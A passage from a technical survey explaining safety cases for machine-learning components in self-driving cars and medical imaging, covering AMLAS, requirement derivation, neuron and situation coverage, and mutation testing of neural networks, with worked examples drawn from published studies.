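# Safety cases for machine learning in medical imaging and autonomous vehicles

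## What is a safety case, and what does machine learning change?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor reads it before the system goes into service. The practice developed in industries such as nuclear power, rail, aerospace and defence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists medical devices and air-traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations now require one.

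The main alternative to a safety case is for the developer to follow a prescribed process and the assessor to check that each step took place. That works well once engineers agree on the process. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) preferred an explicit argument for autonomous vehicles because validated standards were lacking and an argument can use whatever evidence suits each claim. The same reasoning applies to any machine-learning component (a trained model and its immediate processing) within a larger system.

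### A small example

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a self-driving car that has to stop at stop signs. A camera supplies a stream of images, and a trained object detector marks the signs in them. Simplified, their argument has the following parts.

- Top claim: the detector meets its safety requirements in the environment where the car will drive.
- Context: descriptions of that environment, of the rest of the car and of the detector's role in it, with the list of requirements.
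- Assumption: the safety analysis of the whole car has produced the right requirements for the detector.
- Sub-claim: the measurable targets set for the model capture what the car needs. Evidence: a review by domain experts, or simulated drives with a detector that just meets the targets.
- Sub-claim: the data are good enough to train and test the model. Evidence: an audit of the data against written criteria.
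- Sub-claim: the model meets its targets on images that played no part in its development. Evidence: test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs.
- Sub-claim: the model still meets them on the car's own hardware. Evidence: integration tests.

The claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is the results that support it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A test report may show that a model scored 0.92 on ten thousand images, but someone still has to explain why that score is relevant to collisions at junctions. Context matters just as much, since a detector that performs well on German road signs may fail on British ones.

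Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the 1990s, and its current definition is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN calls a claim a "goal", a step of reasoning a "strategy" and an item of evidence a "solution", and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from the British safety consultancy Adelard, sets out the other notation, which uses the plainer words of its title and requires every claim to be a statement that a reader can judge true or false. The two notations differ little in substance. Many authors also write "assurance case", a wider term that covers the same kind of argument about other properties, such as security.

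### From harm to evidence

A safety case has to connect a measurement of a model to an injury someone might suffer. Safety engineers make this connection through several levels, working from the top down.

Harm is injury. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a missed pedestrian or a missed tumour, and risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hazard can arise without a malfunction. A detector that misses a sign in fog may be working as built, so the car industry has one standard for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and another for the limitations of working systems (ISO 21448).

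In the stop-sign example, the harm is a collision and the hazard is a car that enters a junction without stopping. Paterson and colleagues start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They combine this with the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The detector processes many frames of each sign, so the frame rate and the car's decision logic determine how many of those frames need a correct detection. The resulting requirement is that the detector must be correct in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. That distance is based on the car's top speed and worst-case braking. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

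These requirements make sense only in the context of the whole car. At thirty frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% means the system detects a nonexistent sign about every three seconds, so the decision logic must never brake on the basis of a single frame. The 95% figure also doesn't show whether the missed frames are spread out, which would be harmless, or all fall on the same half-hidden sign.

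The developer must then translate the component requirements into a target for the model. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This is a standard score for object detectors that combines the share of objects found, the share of detections that are correct and the fit of the boxes drawn around them. They also require the model to keep this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obscuration and damage to the sign. The numbers are illustrative, but the example shows how easily a model can meet its target and still break a component requirement. If every test image showed a sign within 80 metres, a detector that raised no false alarms but found only 90% of the signs could score 0.90 and pass, although it would break the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must show separately that meeting the target satisfies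 all three component requirements. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes how other researchers write this link as a contract, in which the component must achieve a stated performance as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions.

Every level depends on a description of where and how the system will work. For an automated vehicle, this is the operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, such as types of road, weather and light. The medical counterpart is the intended use. For a cancer-screening system, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires the description to cover the permitted types of X-ray machine, the clinical pathway and the extent to which an independent clinician scrutinises the output. The operational profile adds the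 frequencies that both descriptions omit. It is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. For example, a car's operational design domain may include fog even if fog occurs in only two of every hundred hours of driving.

### What a trained model takes away

Conventional safety engineering for software depends on a written specification. Engineers refine the safety requirements into a design and the design into code, checking the result of each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps control.

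In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody has written rules that include a wheelchair user, a child in a carnival costume and a man carrying a mattress but exclude a figure on a billboard. "Lesion" is similarly hard to define. Such categories seem to need examples as well as rules, which is the reason for using machine learning.

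A training set cannot replace a specification, because it is a finite and possibly unrepresentative sample, while a specification covers all the cases of a kind, which may be infinitely many. Good performance on the training set does not verify the model, because training adjusts the model to fit those examples. These problems are worst for rare cases, and dangerous situations tend to be rare.

In medicine, even the labelled examples are open to dispute. Hawkins and colleagues report an experiment by Krause and colleagues on the grading of retinal images. Three specialists settled the labels first by majority vote and then by discussion. The same model made 30% fewer errors when judged against the second set of labels. What counted as "diseased" therefore depended partly on how the three specialists resolved their disagreements.

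Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that developers can still state the high-level requirement completely ("identify pedestrians"), carefully specify what the data must contain, and add partial rules. For instance, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a simple height check can discard some false detections. Such rules are useful, but they do not fully define what makes something a pedestrian.

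A neural network also has no readable logic. A reviewer can read a conventional program line by line and check what each branch is for, but a network consists of millions of numerical weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the software methods in ISO 26262 still apply when the specification or a readable implementation is missing, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods no longer apply, even if the implementation is readable. With a specification but no readable implementation, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, but almost all of the testing methods still do. A pedestrian detector usually lacks both. They did not score that case, but it can only be worse than lacking one, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half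 of the testing methods still apply. This estimate counts applicable methods and doesn't measure lost safety, but it explains why safety cases for machine learning rely so heavily on testing.

The third change is that a system's behaviour depends on its training data. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure. Men made up 93.6% of the patients in its training data, so its reported accuracy may not carry over to women. Conditions in use can also drift away from those in the training data. Retraining, even on the same data, can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, and Salay and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

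Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that generative AI undermines nearly every premise of the classical safety case, because developers discover a model's capabilities only after training and a supplier may change the model without notice. Most of these problems do not apply to a pedestrian detector or a retinal classifier with fixed weights and a single task, so some of the classical premises still hold. The model's task is known, its error rate can be measured, and engineers can place other safeguards around it.

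### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a trained model. Hawkins and colleagues published the first version in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument. It is meant mainly for models trained on labelled examples before they enter service.

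1. Scoping. The team describes the component, the surrounding system and the environment, and takes from the system's hazard analysis the safety requirements that fall to the component. A backup sensor or a supervising clinician can reduce what the model has to achieve alone, though the team must allow for people who trust the machine too readily.

2. Requirements. The team turns those requirements into measurable targets for performance and for robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In one example, the car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model this becomes a limit on the box drawn around each person, which may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains them. Experts or simulations then check that the targets still express the original intent.

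3. Data. The team sets criteria for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A relevance criterion for a diagnostic model might restrict the images to types of X-ray machine in use in British hospitals. The team then assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and collects the last of these independently of the developers.

4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models, test them on the internal test data and keep a log of their choices with the reasons. Several candidates may meet every target. Choosing among them then means deciding how many false alarms to accept for fewer misses, which is a safety decision even when it looks like routine tuning.

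5. Verification. The team tests the chosen model on the verification data and, where possible, proves some of its properties. These data deliberately contain a surplus of difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. A score on them is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

6. Deployment. Engineers install the model on the target hardware, where it may have to run with less precise weights, and repeat the tests there. They also set up monitoring for conditions outside those that the safety case assumed. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer system whose use in clinics exposed a hazard absent from the original analysis: the model classified a sample correctly as cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

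The stages feed back into one another, so a failed test in the fifth stage may send the team back to collect more data or rewrite a target. AMLAS is still in use, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists it among the recent methods for machine-learning systems. AMLAS helps teams identify which claims need support more than it helps them decide how much support is enough. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics for the requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

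### A pedestrian detector and a retinal classifier

Two systems with published safety arguments can serve as running examples. The first is SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built and tested in a simulator (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). A neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and the car brakes when a collision is likely. If the network misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them. A false detection can make the car brake hard on an open road and risk being struck from behind. Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply AMLAS comprehensively, apart from its developers. They deliberately chose a minimal operational design domain, but the safety case was still large, drawing on the 34 items of evidence and documentation that AMLAS calls for. Because SMIRK has run only in simulation, it provides stronger evidence that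 such an argument can be written than that a real car would be safe.

The second is a deep-learning system that diagnoses retinal disease and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Picardi and Habli developed an assurance case for it in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*. They wanted the argument to address the clinical context and not only a score that matches or exceeds a benchmark. A patient can lose their sight if a referral is missed, and an unnecessary referral takes up an appointment that somebody else may need, so the acceptable balance between the two errors depends on the clinic as well as the model.

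For either system, a developer can offer four kinds of technical evidence about the model and its tests. Test coverage measures how much a set of tests exercises, such as neurons inside the network or situations on the road. A mutation score is the share of deliberately faulty copies of the model that the tests can distinguish from the original. Adversarial testing searches for slight changes to an input that make the model give a wrong answer. Formal verification proves mathematically that the model has a stated property for every input in a stated set.

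## What does test coverage say about a neural network?

Coverage began as a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise an ordinary program. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that run at least once during testing, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its "if" decisions that occur. A fault in a line that never runs cannot make a test fail, so a low score indicates untested code. One standard for European space software requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality, as Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues note in *DeepGauge* (2018).

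Guidance for the most critical aircraft software specifies a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate it in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", which has three conditions and can be covered with four tests.

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
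| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 already make every condition, and the whole decision, both true and false. The other two show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For instance, tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision changes.

Coverage is most useful when engineers derive the tests from the requirements and then check which code those tests ran. Ashmore and Banks (2021) explain why in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*. If every test passes but part of the code never ran, the requirements omit something the program does, the program contains behaviour nobody asked for, or the tests are incomplete. Engineers can find out which by reading the lines that didn't run. If the tests pass with full coverage, there is some reason to believe that the requirements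 describe both what the program does and what it does not do, although errors can remain.

Ashmore and Banks, who work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, list four conditions on which this reasoning depends. The requirements must be complete, engineers must be able to break them down to the level of small units of code, each unit's behaviour must follow closely from its structure, and coverage must be easy to measure. They conclude that neural networks meet none of these conditions. Nobody can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian, and no requirement corresponds to a single neuron. The link between the activity of neurons and the behaviour of the network is indirect and poorly understood, and highly optimised hardware may not expose individual neurons. Ashmore had experience with coverage criteria for neural networks, having earlier helped Sun and colleagues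 design some.

### Counting active neurons

Code coverage is nearly useless for a network, because almost any input passes through the same lines of code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten random test inputs through each of fifteen networks and executed 100% of the code every time. They proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small computing unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into a single output, and it counts as active if that output exceeds a chosen level. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

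NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one input x in T) ÷ (total number of neurons)

Here T is the test set, t is the activation level, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. (The published formula has a "for all" sign in place of "at least one", but Pei and colleagues explain in words that one input is enough.)

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate neuron coverage for a network with five hidden neurons and one output neuron, whose outputs they scale to lie between 0 and 1. For one input, four of the six neurons have outputs above 0, so coverage at that threshold is 4/6, or 67%. Only one neuron exceeds 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%. A second input that activated one of the two neurons with no output above 0 would raise the first figure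 to 5/6. Coverage does not depend on whether the network's answer is right.

The activation level matters just as much for large networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested ResNet56, a standard image classifier, on the unaltered test images and measured coverage of 95% at level 0 and 1.3% at level 0.75. A coverage figure therefore means very little without the level. At a low level, the score also soon stops being informative, because a few training inputs can be enough to reach 100%, as Sun and colleagues point out.

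Pei and colleagues had a reasonable argument for measuring neuron coverage. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit activated about 74 of the same neurons, while two images of different digits shared about 46. Neuron coverage therefore tends to rise as a test set becomes more varied. They also used the measure in a search that takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an image until one network's output differs from the others', while also trying to activate a neuron that has so far been inactive. The search found a driving network that steered correctly to the left on one image but to the right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

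That search relied heavily on disagreement between networks. In three runs on digit images, adding the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements found, for example from 871 to 776. But the altered images differed more from their originals, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of greater diversity.

### Finer criteria

One output above a neuron's level tests only a small part of its range. Ma and colleagues therefore record each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data and divide that range into k equal sections. Their k-multisection coverage is the fraction of these sections, across all neurons, that the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of its five sections, or 60%. Outputs below 0 or above 10 fall in what Ma and colleagues call the corner-case region, which they count separately.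 The criterion can compare test sets but not single tests. One input reaches just one section of each neuron, so almost every input scores the same, as *DeepGini* (2019) points out.

Sun and colleagues borrowed the idea behind the aircraft criterion. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, they require two tests between which the first neuron switches on or off, the second neuron switches too, and every other neuron in the first neuron's layer stays in the same state. In their small example, changing the input from (0.1, 0) to (0, −1) switches off one neuron in the second layer but not its two neighbours, and a neuron in the third layer also switches off. This shows that one neuron can affect another, which counting active neurons cannot show. Full coverage is also much harder to reach under this criterion than under a simple count.

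Another approach compares each test with the training data. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) defines an input's surprise as the difference between the network's behaviour on that input and on the training data. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to calculate it. One estimates how likely it is that the network was trained on a similar input, and the other measures the distance between the neuron outputs for the new input and those for training inputs. A good test should be surprising but not too surprising. For a pedestrian detector, the tester learns little from a near-copy of a training image, and an image of random static is irrelevant to driving. To turn surprise into a coverage score, the tester sets a lower and an upper bound, divides the range between them into intervals, and counts the intervals that the tests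 reach.

Many other criteria exist. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes some that count combinations of neurons within a layer, clusters of similar outputs, or paths through several layers. All of them measure how varied the network's internal activity is, and a safety case needs evidence about whether that variety helps to find errors.

### Does higher coverage find more defects?

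In early work, Ma and colleagues found that ordinary test data mostly stayed within the neurons' usual ranges, and that adding adversarial examples, the altered inputs that adversarial testing finds, raised coverage. They inferred that higher coverage might mean a better chance of finding defects. But their results show only that one kind of unusual input raises coverage, not that a test set built for high coverage will find more errors.

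Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that second claim. They took two standard attack algorithms and added a term that rewards a more even spread of activity across neurons, which tends to raise coverage. They then generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight models: six image classifiers and two networks that predict a steering angle. For each combination of model, attack and activation level, they calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and its defect detection rate. Of the 64 results, two showed a strong positive correlation, 33 showed a negative correlation, and eight had no correlation to report.

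Changing the activation level could reverse the sign of the correlation. For one digit classifier under one attack, the correlation was −0.67 at level 0 and +0.76 at level 0.2. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher, which is a serious drawback if the tests are meant to represent conditions on a road or in a clinic.

These results are stronger evidence that coverage is unreliable than that it is harmful. More than half of the 64 correlations were weak, whether positive or negative. A "defect" in this experiment is a successful attack, so the results are not direct evidence about failures in ordinary conditions, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in the rain. The extra term also competes with the attack, whose average success rate was 65% without the term and 35% at its highest weight. This may explain some of the negative correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues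 write, "We do not claim that NC is useless," but they warn against making it the goal of test generation.

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models. It compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that merely contain noise, and the former added only 0.32% more coverage. Coverage tracked simple kinds of diversity, such as the spread of tests across categories, in 30 of 33 configurations. Language models differ greatly from pedestrian detectors, but both studies suggest that these coverage criteria respond much more to novelty than to error.

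### Neural Coverage and its critics

One response was to design a better criterion, such as Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It does not require the tester to choose an activation level or a number of sections. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the neuron's outputs over the test set. For a layer, it also includes how the outputs of different neurons vary together. The final score is the sum of the layers' scores. In the team's experiments, Neural Coverage outperformed the older criteria.

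Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the variance-based score is not a coverage criterion at all, because adding tests can lower it. In their example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a single neuron, so the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, even though the first two tests are still included.

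Yuan and colleagues had noticed this problem and proposed ignoring any tests that would lower the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100 and the later pair is ignored. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and the second pair raises it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The largest gap between the best and worst score was 10.42%, for a network tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

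Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so a developer cannot convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. The older criteria avoid all three problems by dividing the outputs into a fixed number of targets, but that brings back the arbitrary activation levels. Kim is also the first author of the work on surprise, a rival approach, but readers can easily check the arithmetic.

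Kim and colleagues accept that Neural Coverage may still guide automated test generation. A generator needs some signal about what to try next, but the coverage percentage doesn't have to be meaningful. They also object to judging any coverage criterion by its response to attacks. A test set of only edge cases may reveal many faults but leave ordinary cases untested. This objection also applies to the experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues, which measured defects only by successful attacks.

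### Covering situations

Coverage can also be measured over the situations in which a system operates. Situation coverage is the share of relevant situations, such as night with rain, that a test set contains. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed it at the University of York in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. The tester lists the factors that matter, gives each a few values and makes a grid of the combinations. Here is an invented test set for a pedestrian detector, with the number of images in each cell.

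| Weather and light | Adult on foot | Child on foot | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 4,000 | 900 | 60 |
| Clear, night | 1,100 | 80 | 4 |
| Rain, day | 700 | 120 | 5 |
| Rain, night | 150 | 6 | 0 |

Eleven of the twelve cells contain an image, so coverage is 92%. If a cell needs at least 30 images to count, coverage falls to 8 out of 12, or 67%. The second figure is less misleading, because the test set has only four wheelchair users on clear nights, and a detector that missed half of all such users would still have about one chance in sixteen of finding all four. The grid also shows a gap that would be hard to see in average accuracy, because wheelchair users make up only about 1% of the images.

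The same method works for a retinal classifier, with factors such as camera model, disease stage and image quality.

Each added factor multiplies the number of cells. Adding five types of road, four bands of distance and three degrees of obstruction turns these 12 cells into 720. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049. A tester can reduce the number of cases by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. In the grid above, six well-chosen images can include every pair, but they may leave out a child in the rain at night. A method called input domain coverage doesn't need a list of factors. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a second neural network compresses the inputs into a small set of learned features, and the tester covers combinations of those. This coverage correlated strongly with fault detection, but an assessor may find it hard to say what a missing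 combination of learned features means on the road.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the grid to things that can go wrong with a car's camera. It sorts 22 factors, including scratches on the lens, ageing electronics and distortion by the windscreen, into five groups and combines factors only within each group. After impossible combinations are removed, the groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells, 252 in total. Crossing the groups would give about 80.6 million cells, without counting features of the scene such as pedestrians and roads.

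Shahbeigi and colleagues use the grid to write requirements, not to generate tests. For example, they attach a row of the grid to the AMLAS requirement to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, which must then hold "under all conditions defined in" that row. This makes a vague demand for robustness specific enough to check. The paper proposes the method without an experiment and leaves open how to choose the most important rows.

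In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026), who works at the car-software company CARIAD, defines overlapping "risk slices" of the data, such as night scenes, small or distant pedestrians, and pedestrians near vehicles that may hide them. Each slice has a weight that rises with the severity of a miss, how often the condition is likely to occur, how hard it makes detection, and the danger that people will trust the system too much. An image's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and the tester examines the images with the highest scores first.

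Hüger selected 200 images this way in a trial with 1,000 street images and an off-the-shelf detector. The detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risk slice in 98.5% of them, compared with 34.0% of 200 images chosen at random. The comparison favors the method because only 366 of the 1,000 images belonged to any slice and a miss outside the slices did not count, so a random sample could be expected to score at most about 37%. The detector was also very weak, finding only 4.5% of the pedestrians in the random sample. The trial shows that the scoring concentrates effort on the conditions an engineer has named, but it can't show whether those were the right conditions.

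Hüger's reporting rule may be more useful than the score. Under this rule, the tester reports every result but states which slices have too few images to support a conclusion. In the trial, night scenes made up 0.2% of the 1,000 images and glare 0.3%, and no selection method could make up for so few examples.

### What coverage can support in a safety case

A neuron coverage score can support a claim that the tests produced varied activity inside the network, but not a claim about how often the network misses a pedestrian or a lesion. None of these studies links a level of coverage to a rate of failure. Ashmore and Banks suggest more modest uses. A developer can compare the activity that the training data and the independent verification data produce in the network, decide whether more training data would add anything, or watch for unusual activity once the system is in service. If verification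 images from a new hospital activate neurons that the training images rarely did, the developer has good reason to examine those images, even if accuracy is still high.

Situation coverage is more closely connected to safety, because the grid can come directly from the operational design domain or the intended use. It can support a claim that the test set contains at least a stated number of examples of every listed situation. With test results for each cell, the developer can also claim that the model met its target in each one. An assessor can question whether the list of factors is complete and whether the labels are correct. If the grid has no column for a man carrying a mattress, it won't show that the test set has no examples of this. Hüger used a detector to help tag small and partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector may miss the people who are hardest to see.

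Even a full grid does not give an error rate for everyday use, because it counts rare and common cells equally. An empty cell is easier to interpret, because it means the developer has no direct evidence about that case. If a test set has no wheelchair users in the rain at night, the developer must collect some images of them, find another safeguard, or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain.

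## What does a mutation score say about a test set?

Mutation testing measures whether a test set detects deliberately inserted faults, whereas coverage measures how much of the program the test set exercises. The engineer makes copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A faulty copy is called a mutant, and the rule that produces it is a mutation operator. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If no test kills it, the mutant survives.

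Suppose a program brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away, and a mutant brakes at 20 metres or less. Tests at 10 and 30 metres give the same results for both programs, so the mutant survives. A test at exactly 20 metres kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, and each surviving mutant may indicate a missing test.

An equivalent mutant always gives the same output as the original program, so no test can kill it. For example, if a program returns the larger of two numbers using "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b", changing ">" to "≥" does not change the output. Equivalent mutants should not count against the tests, but no general method can identify them all.

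Two assumptions link deliberate faults to accidental ones. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones. Good evidence supports this link in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a study of several Java projects in which mutation scores correlated with the detection of real faults, and another at Google in which tests written to kill mutants found real bugs in production systems.

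### Altering the network or its training

Ordinary mutation tools work badly on the program that trains a network, because even a slight change to the code can crash it or visibly ruin the training. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2018) therefore introduces operators designed for deep learning. Some alter a trained network directly, such as by adding noise to its weights. Others alter the training data or the training program, so the developer has to train a new network.

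Ma and colleagues did not try to imitate human mistakes, but Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) did in *DeepCrime*. They examined three collections of real deep-learning faults, drawn from programmers' forums, code repositories and interviews. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test would catch those, and derived 35 operators from the rest. Their tool, DeepCrime, applies 24 of these before training. Typical operators of both kinds include the following.

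| What changes | Operator | Fault it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Give some images the wrong label | Labelling mistakes |
| Training data | Delete a share of the images | Too little data |
| Training data | Delete images from the rarer classes | Unbalanced data |
| Training program | Change the number of passes through the data | Poorly chosen training time |
| Training program | Change the loss function, the error that training minimises | Poor design choice |
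| Trained network | Add random noise to weights | None in particular |
| Trained network | Invert the activation of neurons | None in particular |
| Trained network | Duplicate or remove a layer | None in particular |

### How to kill a mutant when training is random

In an ordinary program, one changed output is enough to kill a mutant. Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so two networks trained on the same data with the same code will disagree about some images. A network and its mutant may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the inserted fault, so DeepCrime compares groups of networks.

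1. Train the original network 20 times.
2. Insert the fault and train the mutant 20 times.
3. Measure the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set.
4. Check that the difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05). This means that a difference at least this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the fault had no effect.
5. Check that the effect size is at least 0.5. The effect size is the difference between the two mean accuracies, divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among retrained networks.

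The test set kills the mutant if the difference passes both checks.

This rule can detect very small changes. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022) trained a digit-reading network 200 times and found a mean accuracy of 99.15%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. With 20 networks in each group, a difference of roughly 0.64 standard deviations is enough to be significant, which here is about 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000. Detecting a fault that would hardly matter in use can therefore raise a test set's mutation score.

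### Calculating the score

Many operators have a setting, such as the share of training data to delete. DeepCrime calculates a score for each operator from the settings that the data can detect:

MS = (settings killed by both the test set and the training data) ÷ (settings killed by the training data)

Humbatova and colleagues give an example in which the operator can delete up to 99% of the training data. On the training data, every mutant with more than 5% deleted differs detectably from the original. On the test set, the difference is detectable only from 25% upwards. The test set's score for this operator is the second range divided by the first, (0.99 − 0.25) ÷ (0.99 − 0.05), or 0.79. The overall mutation score is the average across operators.

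DeepCrime divides by what the training data can detect to handle equivalent mutants. A network should be most sensitive to the examples it learned from, so if even those don't reveal a fault, DeepCrime treats the mutant as probably equivalent and leaves it out. In the five systems that Humbatova and colleagues tried, for instance, the training data never killed a mutant made by removing the validation data.

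This makes the training data the benchmark, which is a serious limitation for a safety case. If a pedestrian detector's training data contain no wheelchair users, a test set without wheelchair users can still get a mutation score of 1.

Ma and colleagues use a different formula from DeepCrime's, so the same score means something different under each. They found that a large test set easily kills a mutant if one changed answer is enough, so they count kills separately for each class. A test set kills a class of a mutant if it has an image of that class that the original model classifies correctly and the mutant does not. The score is the number of killed classes, added up over all mutants, divided by the number of mutants times the number of classes. For example, with two mutants and ten digit classes, a test set that kills all ten classes of one mutant and four of the other scores 14 ÷ 20,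 or 0.70.

### Does the score separate strong tests from weak ones?

Ma and colleagues compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with test sets of the same size that took about 80% of their images from one class. The even sets scored higher for all three networks. This is reassuring but not surprising, because a formula that counts classes tends to give a higher score to a test set with plenty of images from each class. The formula does not explain why the even sets also exposed more errors per image. For one network with retrained mutants, the average error rate was 17.2% on the even test data and 13.4% on the skewed data.

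In a harder test, Humbatova and colleagues used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks, to score original test sets and deliberately weakened ones. For two classifiers, they made the weak set by keeping only images or recordings that the model classified with full confidence, which removed the borderline cases. For two models that predict a number, they kept the inputs on which the errors of retrained models varied most.

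| System | DeepMutation++, weak set | DeepMutation++, original set | DeepCrime, weak set | DeepCrime, original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reading | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Speaker recognition | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Steering a simulated car | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Direction of gaze | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

DeepCrime separated the test sets far more clearly than DeepMutation++ did. Some of this advantage probably comes from the formulas, because DeepMutation++ averages the share of mutants that each input kills, while DeepCrime scores the test set as a whole. The steering result is also less dramatic than it looks, because the weak set consisted of the 1,000 images on which retrained models were least consistent, and inconsistent results make a statistically significant difference hard to find.

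The experiment shows that DeepCrime can detect a deliberately spoiled test set, but not that its score can rank two carefully built ones, which is the comparison a developer would usually want. An ordinary digit test set already scored 1.00, the maximum, so adding rare or difficult digits could not have improved its score.

A high score may also come from easy or redundant mutants, which add to the score without making the test set any better. Changing the loss function often produced mutants that a large share of inputs could expose. Of the digit reader's 75 killable mutants, 38 were redundant, meaning that the inputs that killed some other mutant would generally kill them too.

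### Would another team get the same score?

Altering a trained network can produce mutants whose accuracy varies widely. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) made two mutants of one digit-reading network with the same neuron-inverting operator, and their accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. When they made one mutant from each of two networks trained with the same code and data, the gap was 63 points.

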